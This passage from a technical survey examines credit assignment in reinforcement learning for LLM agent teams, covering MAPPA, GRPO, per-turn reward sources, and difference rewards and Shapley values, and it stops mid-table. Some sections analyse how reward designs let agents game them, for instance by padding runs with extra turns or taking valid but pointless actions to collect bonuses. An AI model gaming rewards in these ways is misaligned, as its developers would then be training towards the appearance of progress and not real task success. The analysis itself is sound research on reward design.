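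The difference is large. The table is based on the blog post's scores for the failed run, with one action per agent and no penalty for drift. The scores are normalised as if that run were the whole batch.

| Agent | Coach's score | Sum within agent | Advantage | Sum across agents | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer | 3 | 0.3 | −1.30 | 1.7 | +1.01 |
| Modeler | 8 | 0.8 | +1.14 | 1.4 | +0.36 |
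| Analyst | 6 | 0.6 | +0.16 | 0.6 | −1.36 |

Summing rewards across agents credits the Data Engineer with everyone else's rewards, because it acts first. The update therefore reinforces the Data Engineer's mistake most strongly, even though that mistake ruined the run, and discourages what the Analyst did, even though the Analyst was not at fault. Longer training reduces the harm, because a Data Engineer that saves all its files will usually receive an even higher total. But a single update would move the weights in the wrong direction.

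Summing rewards within each agent avoids this problem, but the final metrics then affect only the Analyst's returns, apart from a small effect on the batch mean. The Data Engineer and the Modeler learn entirely from the coach's opinion of their work at the time. The coach has some evidence of the model's quality, because the Modeler's prompt requires it to print its validation results. But those are the Modeler's own figures, and they will overstate the model's quality if the Data Engineer has leaked information from the test data into the training data. Summing across agents would make both agents' returns depend on the true result, including any reduction the caps make to the Analyst's score.

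### Position and length

Even within one agent, a sum of non-negative scores depends on how many turns are left. If the Modeler takes five turns and gets a 6 for each, the returns-to-go are 3.0, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. If these were the whole batch, the advantages would run from +1.41 for the first turn to −1.41 for the last, although the coach rated all five turns equally.

Most of this position effect is noise rather than bias. The probabilities of all the actions available in a given situation add up to 1, so training can't make all of them more probable. If every possible first action gets the same bonus just for coming first, the resulting changes to the weights cancel out over many runs. But MAPPA has only 32 runs per update, so much of the bonus doesn't cancel. Subtracting a separate average for each turn number would remove most of this noise.

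Length is a more serious problem because the agent can influence how many turns it takes. Suppose the Data Engineer can do the work in one turn that the coach scores 9, or spread it over three mediocre turns that score 5 each. The return at the first turn is 0.9 for the fast version and 1.5 for the slow one. Both versions start from the same situation, so the difference doesn't cancel, and training will favour the slow one. An extra turn raises the sum unless the coach gives it a 0 or the penalty for drift exceeds its score. Normalising afterwards doesn't help, since it subtracts the same mean from both returns and leaves their order unchanged.

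Several fixes are possible, each with a drawback. A discount factor of about 0.52 or less would make the single good turn worth more than the three mediocre ones, but it would also give almost no weight to consequences several turns later. Averaging the remaining scores instead of summing them gives 0.5 against 0.9, which is the right order. However, an agent would then lose credit for following an excellent turn with a necessary but ordinary one. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward before summing gives 0 against 0.4, but on hard tasks, where most scores fall below 5, this would teach the agent to give up early.

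MAPPA limits each agent to between two and five turns, which contains the damage. It is hard to tell whether the effect occurred at all. Li and colleagues tracked response length and, for the mathematics team's coding agent, the share of actions that contain a tool call. With Qwen3-4B, responses became shorter and tool calls more common. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents learned to use tools more effectively, but neither measure counts turns, and an agent that had learned to spread its work over more and shorter turns might produce the same pattern. Plotting the average number of turns per agent over training would show whether the effect occurred.

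### Why not GRPO?

Li and colleagues reject GRPO because every agent after the first gets different inputs in each attempt at a task. In one attempt the Modeler may receive well-chosen features, and in another a table with half its columns missing. If the coach scores the Modeler's work 8 and 5, GRPO would attribute the difference to the Modeler even though the Data Engineer caused it. They also decided against fixing this by running the Modeler several times on a single frozen set of files, because that needs separate rollouts for every agent and prevents the agents from adapting to one another as they learn.

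Their objection is sound, but it also applies to REINFORCE++, which compares the Modeler's 8 with a batch mean that includes the returns of other agents on other tasks, whose inputs differ even more. Subtracting either mean leaves the average direction of the update roughly the same, but a poorly matched mean makes the update noisier. The argument therefore shows that GRPO loses its usual advantage in a team, but not that the batch mean is a better baseline.

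Hu and colleagues' point about small groups is the stronger reason for normalising over the batch. With only two attempts per task, GRPO's formula gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the other −1 whenever their returns differ. Returns of 0.9 and 0.2 therefore produce the same update as 0.7 and 0.6, whereas batch normalisation preserves the size of the gap. *Stronger-MAS* also finds that GRPO's usual groups fail in teams, because prompts differ by role and turn, but it keeps GRPO and forms separate groups for each agent and turn.

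### Keeping the outcome as a separate term

MAPPA leaves it to the coach to merge the final result with its opinion of the last action. An alternative is to keep the outcome as a separate number and combine the two by formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *OpenClaw-RL*, a system that trains agents on what happens after each action, such as a tool's output or a user's reply. For the outcome $o$ and $m$ independent judgements $r_1,\dots,r_m$ of the action at step $t$, the reward is

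$$R_t = o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

They take the formula from an earlier paper, *RLAnything* (2026). They turn rewards into advantages by standardising each reward against the rewards of other actions with the same step number. They considered grouping actions by similar situations instead, but found that situations in real environments, such as a computer terminal, are hard to sort into groups.

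Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), who trained a video-editing agent in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, normalise the two signals separately and then add them:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

$A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of attempt $i$, and $r_{i,t}$ is the average of up to three judgements of its action at turn $t$. The mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ come from the same turn number in other attempts at the same task. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

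The order of adding and normalising matters. For example, the actions at one turn in four attempts at a task might get judgements of 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 (invented numbers). The table shows the advantages for that turn, calculated with the sample standard deviation, if only the first attempt succeeds and if all four fail.

| Method | First attempt succeeds | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1.50, −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
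| Add, then normalise | +1.47, −0.34, −0.79, −0.34 | −0.87, +0.87, −0.87, +0.87 |
| Normalise, then add ($\lambda = 0.5$) | +1.07, −0.07, −0.93, −0.07 | −0.43, +0.43, −0.43, +0.43 |

When the outcomes differ, adding the coach's scores to them before normalising lets the outcomes dominate, because 0 and 1 are much further apart than 0.6 and 0.8. Even the better-rated actions in failed attempts become less probable. Normalising the scores and outcomes separately before adding them increases the small gap between the scores to a standard size, so the probability of those actions barely changes.

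When every attempt fails, the judgements instead have more influence if they are added before normalising. They are then the only source of variation, and normalising scales them to full strength, so the push would be just as large if the judgements were 0.70 and 0.71. With separate normalisation, $\lambda$ halves that push. Both methods therefore extract a signal from groups that give GRPO no signal, but adding first relies most heavily on the scoring model when there is no outcome to check it against.

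Neither formula sums over later turns, so an agent can't raise its advantage by collecting more scores. Only the outcome term accounts for an action's delayed effects, and it spreads them over the whole run as evenly as GRPO does. Comparing actions by turn number can also match unlike actions, since the fourth turn may be the final save in one attempt and an early inspection in another. Late in a long task, only a few attempts may still be running. If two remain, the process term is ±0.71 times $\lambda$ for any difference between their scores, however small.

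Removing the sum also doesn't guarantee short runs. With a fixed $\lambda$, Zhao and colleagues trained an agent that averaged 82 turns, against 45 for training on outcomes alone. The formula contains no bonus for length, so the runs probably grew longer because the judge approved of the extra inspection and reasoning. A separate term does make it possible to reduce the judge's influence during training, and in another run they lowered $\lambda$ to zero between updates 20 and 30. MAPPA has no equivalent setting, because the coach mixes the outcome into each score before the algorithm receives it.

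### Tracing the outcome backward

Li and colleagues propose a different way to use the outcome, which they call *reward backpropagation* and have not tested. They argue that a coach without the final result has to criticise everything that might be improved, including matters of taste, and that it is easier to work out which actions produced the result once it is known.

The proposal has two passes. In the forward pass, the coach scores each action as before, without the outcome, which gives a process reward $p_t$. In the backward pass, it starts from the outcome and the last agent and judges how much of the result that agent's action explains. This share becomes the contribution $\Delta_t$, and whatever remains unexplained goes to the agent before. The final reward combines the two:

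$$f_t = \alpha\, p_t + \beta\, \Delta_t$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty for drift). The contributions should add up roughly to the outcome. At each step the coach explains in words how the previous agent's output affected the result and attaches a score, rather than literally computing the subtraction.

In the failed run, the backward pass would start with the missing submission. The Analyst tried to load a file that didn't exist, so its action accounts for almost none of the failure. The Modeler never needed the file, so the backward pass would assign the whole failure to the Data Engineer. If the failure counts as −1, both weights are 1 and the forward scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, the final rewards are −0.7 for the Data Engineer, 0.8 for the Modeler and 0.6 for the Analyst. Unlike MAPPA's current rules, this method would also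 work for faults that no checklist covers, such as badly scaled features that only show up as poor predictions.

The coach doesn't replay the run with a different action, so its explanation may be plausible but wrong. Working backward also gives later agents priority for both credit and blame. And the requirement that contributions add up to the outcome doesn't fit failures with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the Data Engineer omits X_test.pkl and the Modeler also fails to save its model. Correcting either mistake alone would not rescue the run, so each correction earns zero counterfactual credit, but the backward pass still has to divide a full −1 between the two mistakes. The backward pass would also roughly double the number of calls to the coach, which are already the main bottleneck, and its calls couldn't begin until the run was over. Li and colleagues suggest training a small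 process reward model to imitate the combined scores, which would take less compute but would also reproduce the coach's mistakes.

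## Where else can per-action rewards come from?

A coach's score is one model's estimate of how good an action is. Researchers have also derived per-action rewards from fixed rules, extra runs, comparisons between existing runs, and the known answer to a task. These sources estimate different things. Zhang warns against merging predictive value, plausibility, information gain and causal contribution into one quantity called "credit". The distinction matters in practice because two sources can give the highest reward to different actions in the same run.

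A short example shows how they differ. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, use a question that asks when the Catherine named after Franco Silva's birthplace died. Silva was born in Genoa, and Catherine of Genoa died on 15 September 1510. Suppose that a search agent finds this out in three turns (the run is invented):

1. It searches for Silva's birthplace and gets a list of links.
2. It opens one of the links and reads that Silva was born in Genoa.
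3. It searches for Catherine of Genoa and finds the date of her death.

### Checks on what a turn produced

The simplest source is a rule that a program can apply to each turn, such as whether the tool call was valid or whether a search returned a document containing the answer. The reward records only whether the turn met the condition. The rule needs no extra model, though checking search results requires the known answer or a list of relevant documents. For example, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, introduces a method called GACA that lowers a turn's reward by 0.1 if the action is invalid.

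In the example, all three turns pass a check for valid calls, but only the third passes a check for the answer, although the agent could not have made that search without the second. The answer check would also pass any page that happened to mention the same date.

An agent can satisfy such rules with valid but pointless actions, and normalisation can greatly amplify the effect of a small bonus for doing so. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), a search agent gets 1 for a correct answer and up to 0.2 for using the right format. If eight attempts are all wrong but one has the right format, GRPO reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would a single correct answer among eight equally well-formatted ones.

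### Sampling the rest of the run again

A more direct way to value an action is to return to the state just after it, let the policy finish the task several times, and use the share of successes to estimate the chance of success from that point. The change in this chance from one turn to the next estimates the action's counterfactual credit, which is how much it helped compared with what the policy would usually have done.

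Zhang proves that this kind of comparison is unbiased if both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions. But giving the model the same text again doesn't restore a database or a half-edited file, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* concludes that irreversible actions and random feedback make sampled continuations infeasible at scale for agents.

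The number of continuations is also a problem. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested a common version that samples 16 continuations after each action and labels the action 1 if any of them succeeds. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time from some state, at least one of 16 continuations succeeds 56% of the time. The label is almost always 1 whether the success rate is 30% or 95%. Recording the share of successes would fix this, but with 16 continuations its standard error can be as high as 0.125, which is larger than the effect of many single actions.

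AgentPRM avoids branching by training a separate model to predict the chance of success after each action. It collects 16 complete runs per task. The target for the last action in a run is the actual outcome, and the target for an earlier action combines the model's own predictions for that action and the ones after it, with less weight on distant ones. Over repeated passes, information about the outcome spreads back to earlier actions. This is *temporal-difference* learning, which also underlies PPO's critic. The loss for one action is

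$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat Q_t\big)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2$$

where $M_t$ is the model's prediction after action $t$, $\hat Q_t$ is the target, and $\beta$ is 1. The first term fits the chance of success, which the paper calls *promise*, and the second fits the change since the previous action, which it calls *progress*. If the predictions were perfect, the second term would add nothing, because their differences would be perfect too. With imperfect predictions, it makes the model work harder on the differences, and these are what credit assignment needs.

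Sampling continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, and 2.8 times as many in a grid world called BabyAI. These runs were short, with limits of 6 turns on WebShop and 20 in BabyAI, and the gap should widen as runs get longer. Sixteen continuations from every turn of a $T$-turn run each cover about half the run on average, so together they require roughly $(T-1)/2$ times as many turns as 16 complete runs, or about 30 times as many for a 60-turn run.

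The predictions can be wrong in states that the training runs rarely visited, and they go out of date as the policy changes. Using the difference between two predictions as credit also assumes that the environment is deterministic. If a search engine happens to return an unusually good page, the query gets credit for the luck. Xi and colleagues mostly used their model to choose between sampled actions or runs, and tested it as a training reward only in a smaller experiment with PPO in two simulated environments.

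### Inferring step rewards from successes and failures

Another approach learns step rewards from the results of whole runs, without scoring any step directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues call their version iStar in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2026). They first released it as OPRL in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The method trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside the policy. In each round, the policy attempts every task several times, and a checker or judge sorts the runs into better and worse. The second model then trains on pairs made up of one better run $\tau^+$ and one worse run $\tau^-$, using a version of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method for learning from preferences:

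$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the runs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making the actions in better runs more probable relative to those in worse runs. The reward for an action is

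$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}$$

where $o_{1:t}$ stands for everything the agent has observed so far. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an action gets +0.069 if the second model considers it twice as probable as the old policy did, and −0.069 if it considers it half as probable. iStar normalises these rewards over all the steps in a group of runs and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

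This method requires a second model, usually one that starts as a copy of the policy, but it doesn't require step labels, known answers or extra rollouts. A preference between two runs is enough, so Liu and colleagues could use it for open-ended social conversations, in which another LLM judges the result.

The method's weakness is how it divides a run's total among its actions. Log-probabilities add up over a run, so the loss depends only on the total. Liu and colleagues show theoretically that these totals can represent preferences between runs, but not that each action's share measures its effect. If an agent always follows a useful search with a pointless one, the training runs provide no direct evidence for treating them differently, and the second model may reward both. It can separate them only by learning from runs that contain one without the other. Long actions can also receive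 large rewards because many tiny token-level differences add up.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* uses a similar ratio without training a reward model. The ratio compares the policy after reinforcement learning with the reference policy, so computing a score requires an agent that has already been trained.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

When several runs of a task pass through the same state, the actions taken there can be compared without generating more runs. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison in a method called GiGPO. GiGPO finds identical environment states across a group of attempts, including repeated visits within one attempt, and collects the actions taken from each state. It gives every action a return-to-go with a discount factor $\gamma$. An action's step advantage is its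 return minus the average for the same state, optionally divided by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage with equal weight. Each action's return may come from only one continuation. The extra calculation took about half a second in a 363-second training iteration.

One of the paper's examples starts from a page of search results on WebShop. In one run, the agent clicks the second item, which is wrong, then goes back, clicks the correct first item and succeeds. In another run, it clicks "next page" and fails. GiGPO ranks the three actions correctly because the discount makes the right click worth more than the earlier wrong one.

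The signs of the advantages are less convincing than their order. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the agent buys the item one turn after the right click, the wrong click has a return of 0.86, the right click 0.95 and "next page" 0. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. Training then makes the wrong click more probable because the agent later recovered from it. More runs through the same page would give a better baseline.

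GiGPO depends on recurring states and reduces to GRPO if there are none. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, more than 65% of states recurred. Late in training, most groups contained six to eight actions because all eight attempts followed much the same path, which leaves fewer differences to compare. Liu and colleagues object that repeated states are rare in open-ended language environments, and Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones.

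Grouping by state can also compare decisions made after different amounts of progress, as *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out. For example, an agent that has to put two apples in the fridge may see the same kitchen before and after storing the first one. Leaving the kitchen to look for another apple is sensible in both cases, but the agent is more likely to finish the task in the second.

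GACA keeps GiGPO's two advantages but changes their balance from turn to turn. It calculates how improbable the tokens in a response were on average, using the mean negative log-probability, and divides this by the average for the whole run. The resulting score $c_t$ is above 1 for responses that were unusually surprising. The weight on the step advantage is then

$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

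and the whole-run advantage gets the rest. The reasoning is that an uncertain agent is more likely to be facing a real choice, where local comparison matters most. But an agent can also be uncertain about how to word its reasoning before an obvious click. The paper's theory deals with this by assuming a limit on how much the wording varies when the action stays the same.

### Moving closer to the right answer

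Some methods reward an action for the progress it makes. *SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trains a progress estimator to give each step a contribution, and requires the contributions in a run to add up to its final reward. The policy then trains on these contributions and a signal for whether each action could be carried out. Only the total of the contributions has a known target. They aren't measured at each step, as a chance of success from sampled continuations is, so SPA-RL can divide credit wrongly for the same reason as iStar.

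If the right answer is known, a language model can measure progress without a trained estimator. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (2025), or IGPO, rewards each turn with the change in the probability that the policy gives to the right answer. *A$^2$TGPO* (2026), which builds on this method, explains that the final turn gets the outcome reward instead. Calculating the change in probability needs one extra pass through the model per turn, but no new rollouts. *CIGPO* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that read supplied evidence.

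TRACE changes both the model and the scale. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, take the probabilities from a frozen copy of the initial policy, so the measure stays the same as the agent learns. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of the right answer after $k$ turns. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, and the credit for turn $k$ is

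$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}$$

Halving the gap always earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 earns much more than reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0, which earns 0.02. The credits for a run add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so an agent can't increase the total with redundant searches.

This formula gives too little credit to actions whose benefits come later. For example, a search may only return links, and the probability of the answer then jumps when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore averages a turn's credit with that of the next few turns, and gives turns near the end some of the outcome advantage. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that, with these changes, the exact guarantee about the total no longer holds.

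The log scale can also give too much reward for confirming an answer the agent has already found. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, raising the probability per token from 90% to 99% gives a reward of 2.35, slightly more than the 2.33 for raising it from 10% to 80%. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.62 and 2.01, so this seemingly minor constant determines whether the agent gets more reward for finding an answer or for checking it.

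Answer-based rewards suit questions with short, fixed answers. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026), which uses a related measure in mathematics, lists reliance on structured answers as a limitation. In software repair or report writing, many different texts can be correct, so a low probability for one of them is weak evidence of a lack of progress. The reward also rises as the answer becomes more predictable, even if the agent has not found good evidence for it.

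### One run, two rankings

The search for Catherine's date of death shows how far two reasonable sources of per-action rewards can disagree. The table gives invented values for the probability of the right answer, which IGPO would measure, and the chance of success, which sampled continuations would estimate.

| Turn | Probability of right answer | Change | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
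| 1. Search for Silva's birthplace | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 → 0.60 | +0.30 |
| 2. Open a page that says Genoa | 0.10 → 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.60 → 0.85 | +0.25 |
| 3. Search for Catherine of Genoa | 0.20 → 0.90 | +0.70 | 0.85 → 0.95 | +0.10 |

The two rankings are opposites. The first search adds nothing to the probability of the answer, because a list of links contains no date. But suppose the agent often starts with a vague search for "death of Catherine" and gets lost, so that starting with Silva doubles its chance of success. By the third turn, the agent almost always knows what to search for, so the search on that turn barely changes its chance of success, even though it reveals the answer.

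TRACE's one-turn formula, again with a negligible $\epsilon$, gives the three turns credits of 0, 0.36 and 2.73. Averaging each credit with the next turn's, and ignoring the outcome term, gives 0.18, 1.54 and 2.73, so the first search gets some credit but the order stays the same. Summing IGPO's changes from each turn onward (the return-to-go) gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, so the ranking also depends on how training converts rewards into advantages.

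The chance of success is the more useful measure for training here, because the agent already makes the third search reliably and has more to learn from the first. But estimating that chance with 16 continuations from each of the four states would take 64 more runs, most of them partial, while computing the probability of the answer takes only four model evaluations.

### Critics that know more than the agent

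A critic used only in training can use information that the agent won't have in deployment. *SWEET-RL* (2025) trains agents to write code or design web pages with a simulated human partner. Its critic is given a reference solution hidden from the agent, and learns to score each turn by comparing better and worse runs. The critic then ranks several possible replies at the same turn, and the agent learns to prefer the higher-ranked ones. *CriticSearch* (2025) instead gives a frozen LLM the complete run and the correct answer, and prompts it to judge each search turn.

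HCAPO uses the policy itself as the critic, as Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The idea comes from an older theory of hindsight credit, which compares an action's probability given a successful outcome with its ordinary probability. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(\text{success} \mid s_t)}$$

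A ratio of 2 means that the action doubles the chance of success. HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability that the policy now assigns to the action it took. This needs no new rollouts or separate model, but it needs an extra pass through the policy, as *GraphHCA* (2026) points out.

In practice, HCAPO divides an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the run, rather than by the action's ordinary probability. This can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose that opening a door has a probability per token of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while choosing the right room rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The correct ratios would be 1 and 3, so the choice of room deserves more credit. HCAPO divides 0.9 and 0.6 by their mean of 0.75 and gets 1.2 and 0.8, which favours opening the door. It then multiplies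 the ratio by the run's discounted return. With pass-or-fail rewards, the result is zero for every action in a failed run, so HCAPO can't identify which of them caused the failure.

A critic can also misjudge an agent because it has information the agent lacks. Wu and colleagues measured how extra information changes a search agent's behaviour on 50 training questions. The agent took an average of 17.7 turns with only the question, 3.5 with short pieces of relevant evidence, and 2.4 with the answer as well. A critic that already has the information about Genoa may judge the first two turns of the example unnecessary, although the agent had no other way to get that information.

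Their method, SSPO, therefore gives such a critic a limited role. The critic is a copy of the policy that sees the evidence, and it affects only the runs that failed. The outcome decides whether an action becomes more or less probable, and the critic adjusts only the size of the change. When a run has a negative advantage, the weight on a step is

$$w = \min\left(\frac{P_{\text{agent}}}{P_{\text{critic}}},\ 1+\epsilon\right)$$

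where the two probabilities are those that the agent and the critic assign to the whole step. A step that the critic finds more probable gets a smaller penalty, and a step it finds less probable gets a slightly larger one. These weights may often be extreme, because differences between tokens multiply. If each of 200 tokens is 1% more probable to the critic, the step is about 7 times as probable, and its penalty falls to about 14% of the original.

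### Agents that diagnose their own runs

Two methods from October 2026 have the agent identify its important turns, then check those choices against the outcomes of several runs. In Self-Credit, the agent cites the turns that provided critical evidence each time it summarises a context that has become too long, and again at the end of the run. Training then compares the cited turns across all attempts at the same question. For search agents, two turns match if they retrieved largely the same documents.

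In a successful run, a cited turn normally gets a larger positive advantage than an uncited one. The increase is larger if at least two successful runs and no failed runs cite a matching turn, and there is no increase if any failed run cites one. In a failed run, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failed runs and no successful runs cite a matching turn. Comparing citations across runs discourages the agent from citing everything, and needs neither another model nor extra rollouts.

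Because Self-Credit only multiplies the GRPO advantage by a positive weight, it can't reward a good turn in a failed run or penalise a bad one in a successful run. It also gives no signal if every run has the same result. Yin and colleagues assume that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which is doubtful for searches that build on one another. In the example, the search for Catherine of Genoa depends on the agent having found Silva's birthplace.

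*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes FAULT, a method that can learn from groups in which every run fails. After completing a run, the agent sees the outcome and lists its errors, giving each one a type, a step number and an exact quotation. A program rejects entries whose quotations don't appear in the cited step. A statistical model compares successful and failed runs of the same task to estimate how strongly each type of error is associated with failure, and this estimate sets the error's "price". FAULT then calculates a total penalty for the run and divides it among the faulty steps.

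For example, suppose that a ten-step run contains a repeated search with a weight of 0.5 and a wrong purchase with a weight of 1. Each error occurs in one step out of ten, so the run's error score is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.15$. If the penalty strength is 0.5 (an invented value), the total penalty is 0.075. The repeated search gets a third of it, 0.025, and the wrong purchase gets 0.05. FAULT subtracts these penalties, then calculates advantages in much the same way as GiGPO. It limits the total penalty so that steps in successful runs still score higher on the outcome part than steps in failed ones. The diagnosis receives no reward, which removes the direct incentive to report fewer errors.

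On ALFWorld, FAULT got a usable signal from 95% of groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. GiGPO can learn from some groups in which every run succeeds, because discounting favours quicker successes, but it learns nothing when every run fails, because all its returns are zero. Zhu and colleagues also asked another LLM, which did not see the penalties, to mark the decisive error in each failed run. They scored each method by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position the method gave the marked step, so a perfect score is 1. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and random ranking 0.266. These scores measure agreement with another model's judgement, and nobody replayed the runs to check whether correcting the marked step would have changed the result.

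An accurate quotation shows what the agent wrote, but not whether it was a mistake. The penalties are also based on associations with failure, which may not be causal. Repeated searches may be more common in failed runs because the agent had already gone wrong, in which case penalising them doesn't address the cause of the failure. FAULT needs a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write the first diagnoses, but not once reinforcement learning begins.

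All of these sources can score a single turn. The table compares what each one requires and where it is most likely to go wrong.

| Source | Unit that gets the score | Extra model needed | Extra rollouts needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | Turn | None | None | Valid actions may be useless |
| Sampled continuations | Turn | None | Several from every state | High cost; the environment must be restorable |
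| Learned value function (AgentPRM) | Turn | Value model | Complete runs to train it, but no branching | Predictions fail in unfamiliar states and go out of date |
| Successful and failed runs (iStar) | Turn | Second language model | None | Training fixes only the run's total |
| Same-state comparison (GiGPO, GACA) | Turn | None | None | States must recur and may hide different histories |
| Estimated progress (SPA-RL) | Turn | Progress estimator | Runs to train it | Training fixes only the run's total |
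| Probability of the answer (IGPO, TRACE) | Turn | None for IGPO; frozen initial policy for TRACE | None | Needs a fixed answer and undervalues preparation |
| Critic with hidden information (SWEET-RL, CriticSearch) | Turn | Trained critic or frozen LLM | No complete runs; SWEET-RL samples extra replies | May blame the agent for what it couldn't know |
| Hindsight probability (HCAPO) | Turn | None, but an extra pass through the policy | None | Can favour predictable actions over important ones |
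| Agent's own citations (Self-Credit) | Cited turn | None | None | Can't reward good turns in failed runs |
| Agent's own diagnosis (FAULT) | Turn with a diagnosed error | Stronger model at the start | Initial runs for diagnosis | May penalise symptoms of failure |

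## How is credit divided among several agents?

A team of agents usually shares one reward, because a checker can score only what the whole team produces. Training then rewards or punishes each agent for its teammates' work as well as its own. In the failed data-science run, the Modeler would share the penalty for the Data Engineer's omission, and in a successful run even an agent that contributed nothing would be rewarded.

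As with a single agent, these errors cancel over enough runs, but they add noise. The toy case of independent actions also applies to agents. If $K$ agents contribute equally and independently, the noise in one agent's signal is $\sqrt{K-1}$ times the signal. Multi-agent GRPO gives every agent the advantage of the whole run, and Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *COSAC* that the randomness of the other agents then obscures the effect of any one agent.

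A shared reward gives every agent the same score, so it also fails to show when one is superfluous. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. In some pairings, the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker.

### Comparing an action with a default

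Researchers faced this problem long before LLMs. In 2001 Wolpert and Tumer described *difference rewards*, which compare the team's result with the result if one agent had done something standard instead:

$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, and $c_i$ is a fixed default. The second term removes what the teammates would have earned anyway. It doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so any action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's reward.

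Computing the second term means running the team again or predicting the result. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, predicts it. A central critic $Q$ sees everyone's actions during training and estimates the team's reward for each action the agent could have taken. The advantage is

$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s_i)\, Q(s, a_i', a_{-i})$$

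where $s$ is the overall state and $s_i$ is the part that agent $i$ sees. Instead of a fixed default, COMA subtracts an average over the agent's own options, which researchers call a *counterfactual baseline*. If an agent picks between two actions with equal probability, and the critic values them at 0.8 and 0.4, the baseline is 0.6 and the better action gets +0.2.

COMA doesn't transfer easily to LLM teams. The sum requires a short list of possible actions, but an LLM's action is a whole message. Even with four options each, ten agents have more than a million joint actions for the critic to evaluate. COMA also holds the teammates' actions fixed, which suits agents that act simultaneously, but in a pipeline, later agents respond to what earlier ones wrote. If the Data Engineer had saved X_test.pkl, the Analyst would have written different code, and a comparison that kept the Analyst's old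 code would miss much of the benefit.

### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

The same idea applies to whole agents. Let $v(S)$ be the team's success rate when it uses the agents in the set $S$ and a default replaces each of the others. The *leave-one-out credit* of agent $i$ is the drop in success rate when a default replaces only that agent, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, where $N$ is the full team.

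The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, instead averages an agent's contribution over every group it could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

If the agents join the team one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in $S$ join before agent $i$. This division of credit is the only one that satisfies a linearity condition and has these three properties: the credits add up to the total gain, agents that contribute equally get equal credit, and an agent that never changes the result gets none.

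Take the data-science team, with invented success rates for the Data Engineer (D), the Modeler (M) and the Analyst (A):

| Agents used | none | D | M | A | D, M | D, A | M, A | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
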